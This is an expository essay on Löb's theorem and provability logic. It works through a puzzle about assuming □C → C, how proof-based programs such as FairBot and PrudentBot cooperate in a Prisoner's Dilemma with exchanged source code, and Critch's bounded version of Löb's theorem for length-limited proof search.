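If PA proves that C is unprovable, then PA proves C. This differs from the puzzle's mistaken conclusion that every unprovable statement is true. To derive 2 = 1 from the correct result, we would need a proof in PA that 2 = 1 has no proof in PA, not just the absence of a proof of 2 = 1.

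One reader of Yudkowsky's post found the internal form on Wikipedia and could not see why the outer □ can't be removed from both sides to give (□C → C) → C. The reply was that removing it throughout the proof would turn □X → □□X into X → □X, which is not generally true. More simply, □X → □Y means that if X has a proof, so does Y. X could still be true but unprovable while Y is false.

### What the invalid formula amounts to

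An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. For (□C → C) → C to be false, C must be false while □C → C is true, and that requires □C to be false as well. So the formula fails exactly when C is both unprovable and false, which makes it equivalent to □C ∨ C, "C is provable or C is true". The deduction theorem and its converse then tell us when assuming R is enough:

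PA + (□C → C) ⊢ C if and only if PA ⊢ □C ∨ C.

Some readers tried to repair the puzzle by writing (□C → C) → □C. This is worse because, by the same kind of check, it is equivalent to □C, so assuming it for every C would make every sentence provable. Another reader suggested □(□C → C) → C, which is true for every C if PA is sound. But PA proves that □C → C is provable exactly when C is, so this formula is equivalent to □C → C. The table below compares the candidates, assuming that PA is sound.

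| Formula | Equivalent in PA to | True when | PA proves it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(□C → C) → □C | 0 = 0 | always | always |
| □(□C → C) → C | □C → C | always | PA proves C |
| (□C → C) → C | □C ∨ C | C is true | PA proves □C ∨ C |
| (□C → C) → □C | □C | PA proves C | PA proves C |

The condition in the third row is stricter than it looks. C always implies R, the statement □C → C, because an implication with a true conclusion is true. So if PA + R proves C, then R and C are equivalent in PA, and assuming R amounts to assuming C.

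### A contradiction, a consistency statement and a halting program

**C is a contradiction.** Let C be ⊥, so that R is PA's consistency statement ¬□⊥. If PA is sound, R is true and C is false, so PA + R, which is PA+1, cannot prove C. If it did, the deduction theorem would give PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to PA ⊢ □⊥, and PA would have a false theorem. This is the counterexample that the two answers to the puzzle left open. It shows that (□C → C) → C cannot be proved for every C, by Löb's route or any other. The same argument works when C is 2 = 1, since PA refutes it.

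A late comment on Yudkowsky's post uses models, the structures in which a theory's axioms hold, to explain why PA can't prove R even though R is true. PA's axioms hold for the ordinary numbers, but also in structures with additional elements larger than every ordinary number. If PA does not prove C, then in some of these structures C is false, yet one of the additional elements satisfies the formula "p codes a proof of C". No actual proof corresponds to that element. But PA proves only what holds in all the structures that satisfy its axioms, so it does not prove □C → C.

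Now let C be ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. In this case, PA does prove □C ∨ C. If C is false, PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, including C, and PA can formalise this argument. Assuming □C → C therefore yields C, even though PA alone does not prove C. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because PA does not prove the assumption either.

The assumption in this case, "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is consistent", is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the sentence we wanted to derive, although it sounds almost empty. PA proves that if it proved its own consistency, it would be inconsistent. So the assumption can hold only if PA does not prove its own consistency. Since an inconsistent PA would prove it, PA must then be consistent.

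The argument works for every C that follows from PA's consistency, because if such a C is false, PA is inconsistent and proves C. It does not work for every true C. Let C be "PA+1 is consistent". The assumption □C → C is again equivalent to ¬□⊥, and adding it to PA gives PA+1, which cannot prove its own consistency. So the assumptions □C → C for ⊥, "PA is consistent" and "PA+1 is consistent" are all equivalent in PA, but of these three statements only "PA is consistent" follows from them.

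The puzzle's mistake with Löb's theorem can also be made with Gödel's. One reader correctly observed that if C is unprovable, PA must be consistent, but then added that by Gödel's theorem PA's consistency implies anything at all. Another reader pointed out that anything follows from the provability of PA's consistency, not from the consistency itself, and the first reader conceded.

**Let C be the statement that a particular program halts with a particular output.** If C is true, PA can prove it, because the proof can record the computation and check that each step follows the program's instructions. PA can formalise this argument, so PA ⊢ C → □C for every C of this form. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* credits the logician Solomon Feferman with proving this property for a broad class of provability formulas.

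If C is about the output of a program that halts, C implies □C, so the condition □C ∨ C reduces to □C. Assuming R therefore yields C only if PA proves □C. If PA is sound, □C is then true, so PA already proves C without R.

For example, suppose a program looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Let C be "this program halts". If Goldbach's conjecture is false, PA proves C by checking the run that finds the number. If the conjecture is true, C is false, and the assumption □C → C is true but PA cannot use it to prove C.

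There is no such guarantee for programs that run forever. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* considers an oracle that can determine whether PA proves a given statement, such as that a certain program halts. If the answer is yes, the program halts, because the ordinary numbers satisfy PA's axioms. If the answer is no, the program never halts, since PA would otherwise have a proof that it does. But PA cannot always prove that such a program never halts. If it could, a program could decide whether any given program halts by searching for a proof either way, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

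The sentence "this program outputs 'cooperate'" also has the form that PA can verify. Assuming "if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, then the opponent cooperates" therefore does not help a program establish that its opponent cooperates. The program needs a proof of that implication.

### Adding trust in PA, and adding trust in the result

PA+1 proves □⊥ → ⊥ but does not prove ⊥. This looks like a counterexample to Löb's theorem, and subscripts show why it isn't one. The theorem for a theory T is:

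If T ⊢ □_T C → C, then T ⊢ C.

Löb's theorem applies only when the theory that proves □C → C is the same theory whose proofs □ describes. PA+1 proves □_PA ⊥ → ⊥, which is about proofs in PA. To apply the theorem to PA+1, we would need PA+1 to prove "if PA+1 proves ⊥, then ⊥". That is a stronger statement, because PA+1 proves more than PA does and so could prove ⊥ even if PA does not.

We can go further and add □_PA C → C for every sentence C at once. If PA is sound, all the new axioms are true, so the enlarged theory is sound too. It proves more than PA+1. One of its axioms is "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent", which PA+1 cannot prove, because together with PA's consistency it would imply the consistency of PA+1. Still, the new axioms are only about proofs in PA, not proofs that use the new axioms.

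An axiom about the enlarged theory has to refer to a theory that contains that very axiom. The diagonal lemma makes this possible. "C is provable from PA together with the sentence whose number is x" is an ordinary formula about x, so for any C there is a sentence D with

PA ⊢ D ↔ (□_{PA+D} C → C).

The theory PA + D proves "if PA + D proves C, then C", which is a statement about provability in PA + D itself. All the conditions for Löb's theorem hold, so PA + D ⊢ C. If C is 2 = 1, PA + D is inconsistent.

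Since PA + D ⊢ C, the deduction theorem gives PA ⊢ D → C. C also implies D, because C makes the implication on the right-hand side true. So PA proves that D and C are equivalent, and adding the axiom "this enlarged theory is right about C" has the same effect as adding C. If PA refutes C, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. If C is false but PA cannot refute it, as with □⊥, the enlarged theory is consistent but unsound. If C is true, the new axiom is harmless, but only because adding C would be harmless too.

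PA + D differs mathematically from PA + (□_PA C → C) only in the subscript on □. The two are easy to confuse because someone who reasons in PA and trusts it might describe either axiom as "I trust my own reasoning about C". Adding □_PA C → C gives that person a new theory, and whether that theory is reliable is a further question. Adding D is an attempt to settle that question in advance, but it does so by assuming C. The difference also matters for agents that have to decide whether to trust a successor.

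In 2023 a reader asked why Yudkowsky's essays describe Löb's theorem as showing that a system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent, when the theorem does not directly mention such an assertion. Answering that question, *Why do the Sequences say that “Löb’s Theorem shows that a mathematical system…”?*, Aatu Koskensilta considered the case where C is ⊥, which makes the sentence D equivalent to "PA + D is consistent". A theory that has its own consistency as an axiom is inconsistent, even without any claim that the axiom has been proved. Koskensilta's point was that the difficulty therefore goes deeper than people often take Gödel's second theorem to imply. They take it to mean that theories like PA lack some ability to reflect on themselves, which a suitable axiom might supply. PA actually refutes D, since D is equivalent to ⊥. We can safely add the true sentence "PA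 is consistent" to PA, but "PA is consistent with this sentence added" is false.

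## Two programs that cooperate by proof

### Programs that recognise their copies

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Tennenholtz used it in 2004 as an example of program equilibrium, and Barasz and colleagues later named it CliqueBot. CliqueBot has to contain a copy of its own code to compare with the opponent's. Programmers can arrange this with the same trick that lies behind the diagonal lemma.

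Howard also set out an older argument for cooperating. Two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so each should make the choice that is best if both make it. Two good students who work out the same sum get the same answer in the same way. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. It is controversial, partly because the ordinary game does not guarantee that the players are alike, whereas CliqueBot checks this before it cooperates.

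But the check is far too strict. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) points out that Howard's program was in BASIC and McAfee's was a formula in the language of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to foresee every program worth cooperating with, and whoever wrote those programs would have to foresee this one.

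### FairBot

FairBot ignores how the opponent's code looks. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Vladimir Slepnev introduced a version of it on the forum LessWrong in 2010, and was also the first to show that two FairBots cooperate. Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and FB for FairBot. For every opponent X,

PA ⊢ FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

Slepnev's program searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, because it must always produce an answer. LaVictoire and colleagues drop this limit to simplify the logic. Their agents instead consult an oracle that determines whether a proof of any length exists.

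FairBot's move is easy to work out against some opponents. PA proves in a line or two that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it. PA also proves that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects.

Two FairBots playing each other look much harder to analyze. Each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates, which in turn depends on a proof that the first does, and so on. It seems impossible to start a proof. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection also look equally coherent, since either way each program would be responding correctly to the other.

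Suppose the two FairBots have different code, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the sentence that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. PA can read off from the two programs that A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Only half of each equivalence is needed:

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | code of FairBot 1 |
| 2 | □A → B | code of FairBot 2 |
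| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | a proof of "A and B" extends to a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | from 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, from 4 |

So PA proves that both programs cooperate, which means each search succeeds and both do cooperate. If the programs are exact copies, A and B are the same sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability. As *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* notes, this is a Henkin sentence. Löb answered Henkin's question by showing that such sentences are provable, which is enough to show that the copies cooperate.

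The two FairBots do not both defect, although that outcome looked just as coherent, because each cooperates if a proof exists and defects only if none does. To show that FairBot 1 defects, PA would have to prove ¬□B, and if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any sentence lacks a proof. Patrick LaVictoire gave a similar explanation in the post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues: a short proof that one program cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does, but nothing similar works for defection, because the theory cannot prove that it will never find a contradiction.

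Löb's theorem applies equally to defection. Duclaux and colleagues also study CupodBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Exchanging "cooperates" and "defects" throughout the derivation above shows that two CupodBots defect against each other.

### Proving the implication and assuming it

PA derives line 4, "if it is provable that we both cooperate, then we will", from the two programs' source code, so the line is not a declaration of goodwill. Line 1 describes what FairBot 1 does when its search succeeds, which anyone can check by reading the program. Levine stresses that PA itself must prove the implication, and that our believing it from outside PA is not enough.

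Let E be the sentence "we both cooperate". Suppose an agent, AssumeBot, assumes □E → E without proving it, whoever its opponent is. It then wrongly concludes E by Löb's theorem and cooperates. When two AssumeBots play each other, both cooperate and each earns 2.

Against DefectBot, E is false. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it refutes E, and if PA is consistent, it does not prove E. □E is therefore false, so the assumption □E → E is true. AssumeBot infers a false conclusion from this true assumption and gets −1, while DefectBot gets 3.

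The same inference is behind the 2008 puzzle, but here it leaves AssumeBot open to exploitation. Against DefectBot, the assumption amounts to PA's consistency, which has no bearing on what DefectBot does. AssumeBot can make the same assumption about any opponent, so it always cooperates, exactly as CooperateBot does.

Now suppose we let AssumeBot act on the assumption only if PA proves it. Let P say that the revised agent cooperates, and Q that its opponent does. P then holds exactly when PA proves □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q). By Löb's theorem, that happens exactly when PA proves P ∧ Q, so

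PA ⊢ P ↔ (□P ∧ □Q).

The sentence □Q meets this condition on P, because □Q implies □□Q. Sentences that meet the same condition of this kind are provably equivalent, as de Jongh, Sambin and Bernardi showed, so P is equivalent to □Q. In other words, the revised agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does, which makes it FairBot. Requiring a proof of the assumption is all it takes to turn an agent that cooperates with everyone into FairBot. (FairBot often turns up in disguise like this. *Is there only one FairBot?* collects other definitions that look different and are equivalent to it.)

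### Why FairBot is unexploitable

If PA is sound, it cannot prove that a defector cooperates, so FairBot is unexploitable. A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium. A player who replaces one of them with another program cannot get 3, because that requires defecting while the other FairBot cooperates, and the next-best payoff is the 2 the player already gets.

Consistency alone would not be enough to stop FairBot from cooperating with a defector. Suppose FairBot searches for proofs in the consistent but unsound theory PA + □⊥, and its opponent cooperates if PA contains a contradiction and defects otherwise. The opponent defects, but PA + □⊥ proves that it cooperates, so this modified FairBot cooperates and gets −1. Consistency is enough against ordinary programs that run for a while and then halt. If such a program defects, PA proves this by checking the run, so a consistent extension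 of PA cannot prove that the program cooperates.

The judgment that PA is sound is ours, made from outside. PA cannot even prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. By definition, FB(DB) is equivalent to □DB(FB), and PA refutes DB(FB), so

PA ⊢ FB(DB) ↔ □⊥.

"FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* reports surprise at running into this in a match that should have been trivial. The difficulty arises because FairBot defects only if its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency.

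### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues anticipate the defence that cooperating with someone who trusts you blindly is a virtue, and answer it with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but you know it almost certainly won't. Formally, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that cooperates unconditionally, but nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. LaVictoire makes the same point in a post, using the example of rocks that happened not to fall on someone.

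If you care about the other player, as you might if CooperateBot stood for a person, the payoffs change and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. I think the answer succeeds because the payoffs already include everything the players care about, though we can learn little from it about how to treat trusting people.

PrudentBot (PB) has a second check that separates the two kinds of cooperator. It cooperates with X if and only if

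- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

An opponent that cooperates even with DefectBot fails this check. By the deduction theorem, a proof of a sentence in PA+1 amounts to a proof in PA that ¬□⊥ implies the sentence, so we can write the whole condition in terms of PA:

PA ⊢ PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It plays as follows against the four programs described so far.

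PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, because a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA proves that if PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot, then PA is inconsistent (PB(DB) → □⊥). PA+1 adds the assumption that PA is consistent, so it proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

**CooperateBot.** PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot. But CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1, if it is consistent, does not prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3.

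**FairBot.** The second check asks PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. That statement is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is the very axiom that PA+1 adds, so the proof is immediate. PA can verify that it exists. The second check then drops out of the formula and leaves

PA ⊢ PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB).

FairBot's definition gives FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). As with two FairBots, each program's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates, and Löb's theorem shows in the same way that both cooperate.

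When PrudentBot plays against itself, its second check is again satisfied, because PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, as shown above. This leaves PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB). PB(PB) is therefore a Henkin sentence, so PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

If the second check used PA instead of PA+1, PrudentBot could cooperate with FairBot only if PA proved ¬□⊥. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove this if it is consistent, so the variant would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against itself, because PA cannot prove that the variant defects against DefectBot, for the same reason.

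Using the stronger theory adds no risk of exploitation, because the check in PA alone guarantees that the opponent cooperates. If PA+1 wrongly proved that some opponent defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot would at worst cooperate with a cooperator it could have exploited.

### Agents that use different theories

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different theories. Suppose FairBot 1 searches for proofs in T₁ and FairBot 2 in T₂, where both theories extend PA. Every proof in PA is also a proof in T₁ and in T₂, and PA can verify this. So if PA proves A ∧ B, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A ∧ B, as before. The two theories can contradict each other. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, a FairBot that uses PA + □⊥ cooperates with one that uses PA+1.

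Cooperation can fail when an agent needs a proof that another agent's proof search *fails*. Let FB⁺ be a FairBot that uses PA+1. Against DefectBot, FB⁺ cooperates if and only if PA+1 is inconsistent. To cooperate with FB⁺, PrudentBot would therefore need PA+1 to prove its own consistency, which it can't, so PrudentBot defects. FB⁺ finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects as well, and both get 0. Yet FB⁺ is unexploitable, and both bots cooperate with the ordinary FairBot.

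An agent can get the same effect without mentioning PA+1. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable, since we can apply PA's soundness twice. It also cooperates with itself. If S is the sentence "this agent cooperates with itself", then S ↔ □□S, and since □S implies □□S, PA proves □S → S. But against DefectBot it cooperates if and only if □□⊥, which is equivalent to PA+1 being inconsistent. PrudentBot defects against this agent too.

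Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot would cooperate with more agents, and be just as safe, if it used a theory higher in the series PA+1, PA+2 and so on for its second check. With PA+2, it would cooperate with FB⁺. But for any n, a PrudentBot that uses PA+n for the check defects against a FairBot that searches in PA+n, because cooperating would require PA+n to prove its own consistency.

### Modal agents

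FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on whether PA proves certain statements about what the opponent does, either against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. PrudentBot's list contains DefectBot. An agent with an empty list, such as FairBot, has rank 0, and any other agent must have a higher rank than every agent on its list, which prevents circular definitions.

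The definition also requires that every mention of the opponent's action be inside a □. Otherwise, a match can have several possible outcomes or none. If two agents each cooperate exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy their definitions. If the first agent copies the second's action and the second does the opposite of the first's, no outcome satisfies both definitions.

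If each agent's formula mentions the other agent only inside a □, exactly one outcome satisfies both formulas. Substituting one formula into the other gives a sentence equivalent to a condition in which that sentence appears only inside a □. As with Henkin's sentence, all solutions are provably equivalent, and one of them contains no self-reference. The outcome therefore depends only on the two formulas, not on the rest of the agents' code.

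A modal agent must therefore treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they act alike against everyone. CliqueBot defects against a reworded copy of itself, so it isn't a modal agent.

A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot has to refer to some third program, as PrudentBot refers to DefectBot. Suppose X has rank 0, so its action depends only on what the opponent does against X.

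- CooperateBot's cooperation with X is a theorem of PA.
- If X and FairBot cooperate with each other, FairBot has found a proof in PA that X cooperates. By necessitation, PA also proves that this proof exists, and hence that FairBot cooperates with X.
- X's formula therefore receives a theorem in both matches and gives the same answer. X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

*Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent that uses a weak theory and a strong one to reason only about the match it is actually in. According to the post, the agent cooperates with itself and with some FairBots, and defects against CooperateBot. If the theories come from the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, the argument above shows that the ordinary FairBot cannot be one of the FairBots it cooperates with.

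### Computing the outcome of a match

Filling in a table is enough to determine how two modal agents play, without searching for proofs. It also shows how the cooperation arises.

At level 0, we suppose that PA is inconsistent. Everything is then provable, so every sentence that starts with □ is true. At level 1, we suppose that PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. □C is true at a level if C is true at all lower levels. The agents' formulas mention actions only inside a □, so the agents' actions at each level follow from their actions at lower levels.

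In reality, if PA is sound, every theory in the series is consistent. The actual outcome is therefore the one that the table settles on. It always settles, because a sentence that starts with □ can change from true to false as the levels rise but never back again, and there are only finitely many such sentences in the formulas. C stands for cooperate and D for defect:

| Action | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
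|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against FB⁺ | C | C | D | D |
| FB⁺ against PrudentBot | C | C | C | D |

Two FairBots cooperate at level 0 because every statement is provable there, and at each later level because they cooperated at every level below. Two CupodBots defect at every level for the same reasons. FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, but DefectBot defects there, so from level 1 on there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot defects.

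The table also shows how strong a theory must be to prove that an agent defects. FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 on, and PA+1 proves this. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot only from level 2 on, and the proof requires PA+2.

Logicians call this kind of evaluation Kripke semantics. Barasz and coauthor Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that uses it to compute matches, and according to LaVictoire's post, the group found PrudentBot only after they had that program. In 2026 A. M. Berns formalized the modal agents in a Lean 4 library called ModalAgents. Duclaux and colleagues note that the library uses provability with no limit on proof length.

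### Why no modal agent is clearly the best

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against DefectBot, CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, but it does worse against FB⁺, which cooperates with FairBot. No program can be the best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Some modal agent might still be optimal in another sense.

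The problem remains even if all opponents are modal agents. Whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot, like any agent that defects against DefectBot, earns at most 0. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online introduction to these agents, leaves as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. It doesn't, because its cooperation with itself is equivalent to □□⊥, which is false.

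JustBot is a problem for one possible definition of optimality, which only requires an agent to make the right choice in each match, given how that opponent responds. This definition would excuse an agent for losing to an opponent that punishes it for its behaviour in some other match, which seems fair. JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. The most profitable policy would be to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which would earn 3 from JustBot. But JustBot and FairBot act alike against everyone, so a modal agent has to treat them alike. A program that compares source code could tell them apart.

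Another difficulty is that a modal agent's formula reaches only a finite distance up the series of theories. In the table, WaitFairBot_K defects at every level from 0 to K, exactly like DefectBot, and only then starts to act like a FairBot that uses PA+K. If a modal agent defects against DefectBot, its row in the table settles on D at some level. If K is larger than that level, the agent is already defecting against WaitFairBot_K at level K, so WaitFairBot_K finds no proof of cooperation and never begins to cooperate. Every such agent therefore fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough.

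Readers of LaVictoire's post discussed what an agent should do when it can't prove anything about its opponent. One suggested that cooperating might be a better default when the opponent's program is very long. Others objected that this would reward people for writing defecting programs that nobody can analyse. Another reader worried that defecting by default means defecting against any sufficiently smarter opponent. The reply was that a sophisticated program can still respond to simple opponents in a way that is easy to prove, and that the default harms only programs that keep the opponent from working out how they will respond to it. That seems right for programs whose authors want others to understand them, but it is less reassuring when a program is hard to analyse for reasons its author didn't choose.

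Barasz and colleagues did not rule out a useful notion of optimality. They thought PrudentBot was good enough against the opponents it was likely to meet, since nobody trying to win would write a TrollBot or a JustBot. According to a later comment on Arbital's page, the evidence now suggests that no deeply useful notion of optimality exists for modal agents.

LaVictoire and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. The players would need to exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even the versions of these agents with a limit on proof length might need impossibly long computations.

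## When proofs have a maximum length

The FairBot of the previous section relies on an oracle, which a real program doesn't have. FairBot_k, like Slepnev's original program, searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

Write □_k C for the sentence "C has a proof of length at most k". (The subscript is now a length, not the name of a theory.) For every opponent X and every k,

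PA ⊢ FB_k(X) ↔ □_k X(FB_k).

The limit matters even in easy matches. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot at every k, but it cooperates with CooperateBot only if k is large enough. A proof contains the sentence it proves, so if k is smaller than the length of "CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot_k", the search fails.

One might expect FairBot_k to defect against itself however large k is. In the reasoning Duclaux and colleagues describe, FairBot_k would have to prove that FairBot_k proves that FairBot_k proves, and so on, and this infinite regress cannot fit in a proof of k symbols. A record of the opponent's search wouldn't fit either. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10^k strings of length k alone, so the record would be vastly longer than k symbols.

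Andrew Critch wrote in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, that several acquaintances had instead expected length limits to make no difference to how such agents behave, but that he had seen no satisfactory proof. He supplied one in the 2016 preprint that introduced the parametric bounded version of Löb's theorem, later published in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019). Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate if k is large enough.

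### One proof for all k

Löb's theorem does not hold for a single sentence C and a fixed length limit k. If □_k C means that C has a proof of at most k symbols, then PA ⊢ □_k C → C does not imply PA ⊢ C, because PA proves □_k C → C for every C and every k. There are only finitely many strings of up to k symbols. If one of them is a proof of C, then PA proves C, and the implication follows. If none of them is, PA can verify this string by string, so it refutes □_k C, and the implication again follows. For example, PA proves "if 1 + 2 = 5 has a proof of at most a million symbols, then 1 + 2 = 5" without proving that 1 + 2 = 5.

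The string-by-string check gets longer as k grows, so it gives a different proof for each k. Critch's theorem requires a single proof that covers every k above some bound. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, it reads:

**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let C[k] be a formula with one free variable k. Suppose that for some number k₁,

T ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_k C[k] → C[k].

Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k > k₂, T has a proof of C[k] of length at most k.

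The "for all k" in the hypothesis is part of the sentence that T proves. If C[k] is "1 + 2 = 5" for every k, the hypothesis is that T proves that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction, which amounts to T proving its own consistency. The theorem then agrees with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem that only an inconsistent T can prove its own consistency.

Critch's 2016 statement is slightly more general. It replaces the limit k with f(k), where f can be any computable function that grows fast enough. The conclusion is that T proves C[k] for all k above a threshold.

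Now let C[k] be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If C[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k's search finds one and FairBot_k cooperates, so □_k C[k] → C[k]. T can prove this for all k at once because the argument doesn't depend on the value of k. By the theorem, C[k] has a proof of at most k symbols when k is large, so both copies find one and cooperate. Critch also proves a cooperation criterion for different programs that use proofs about one another's source code.

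The length limits in the hypothesis and the conclusion must differ by some margin. In *Variants of Kreisel's Conjecture on a New Notion of Provability*, Santos and Kahle limit the size of a proof by a fixed computable function of the sentence it proves. For a suitable function, they find a sentence C that has no proof within its limit, even though the statement that □C → C is provable has a proof within its own limit.

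### Keeping count of the symbols

The proof follows the same route as the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem, but every step now has a cost. Choose a length g(k) that is much smaller than k, such as a fixed power of log k. The diagonal lemma gives a formula L[k] with

T ⊢ L[k] ↔ (□_{g(k)} L[k] → C[k]).

1. Suppose that L[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
2. T can check that proof line by line, and a record of the check is a proof of □_{g(k)} L[k]. The record may be much longer than the proof it checks.
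3. The proof of L[k] also extends to a proof of □_{g(k)} L[k] → C[k]. Joining this to the record gives a proof of C[k].
4. If k is large enough, everything so far fits into k symbols. So □_{g(k)} L[k] → □_k C[k].
5. By the hypothesis, □_k C[k] → C[k]. Therefore □_{g(k)} L[k] → C[k], which is equivalent to L[k].
6. T has now proved L[k] for all large k, in a single proof of some fixed length. To get L[k] for a particular k, we only have to substitute that number, which adds roughly log k symbols, because a number k has about log₂ k binary digits. So for large k, L[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and T can prove that it does.
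7. Steps 5 and 6 together give C[k] for all large k, again in one proof of fixed length. Substituting a particular k gives a proof of C[k] that is far shorter than k.

Step 6 corresponds to the necessitation at line 10 of the ordinary proof, which required only that L have a proof. Step 6 also requires that proof to be short.

The length g(k) must be large enough for the proof in step 6, which needs about log k symbols, and small enough that T can check a proof of that length with a proof of fewer than k symbols. Both conditions are easy to meet for large k if checking a proof of ℓ symbols takes a proof of at most cℓ symbols, for some constant c. A polynomial bound also works, since k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. Exponential growth could ruin the argument, because an exponential of a multiple of log k is a power of k, which can be larger than k.

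The argument also shows why the expected infinite regress does not occur. The proof that FairBot_k cooperates does not step through the opponent's search. The number k appears in the proof, but doubling k would add only a few symbols.

### Whether the threshold could be a nonstandard number

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) questioned whether the result applies to real programs. PA cannot rule out the structures mentioned earlier, which contain additional elements larger than every ordinary number. Stevens accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct. But if the threshold were one of these additional elements, the theorem would imply nothing about FairBot_k for any ordinary k. In that case, two copies run in practice would run out of steps before finding the proof.

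Stevens was responding to the fourth version of Critch's preprint, and a fifth followed a month later, on 24 August. The objection fails even against the statement that Stevens quotes. In that statement, "there is a threshold" stands outside the ⊢, so we are making that claim about ordinary numbers, and PA proves a sentence in which a particular finite numeral stands for the threshold. Stevens interprets the whole statement inside the nonstandard structure, including the part that isn't in PA's language. The objection would be more serious if PA proved only that some threshold exists. Even then, if PA is sound, that sentence is true of the ordinary numbers, so there is an ordinary threshold.

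Duclaux and colleagues prove that the threshold in their version is an ordinary natural number. Their FairBot_k searches through actual finite proofs rather than elements of some unknown structure.

### A concrete theory and a machine-checked proof

Critch derived the theorem from four assumptions about the theory: it can express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, introduce abbreviations, and check a proof of ℓ symbols with an amount of work proportional to ℓ. These assumptions don't specify which theory the programs use.

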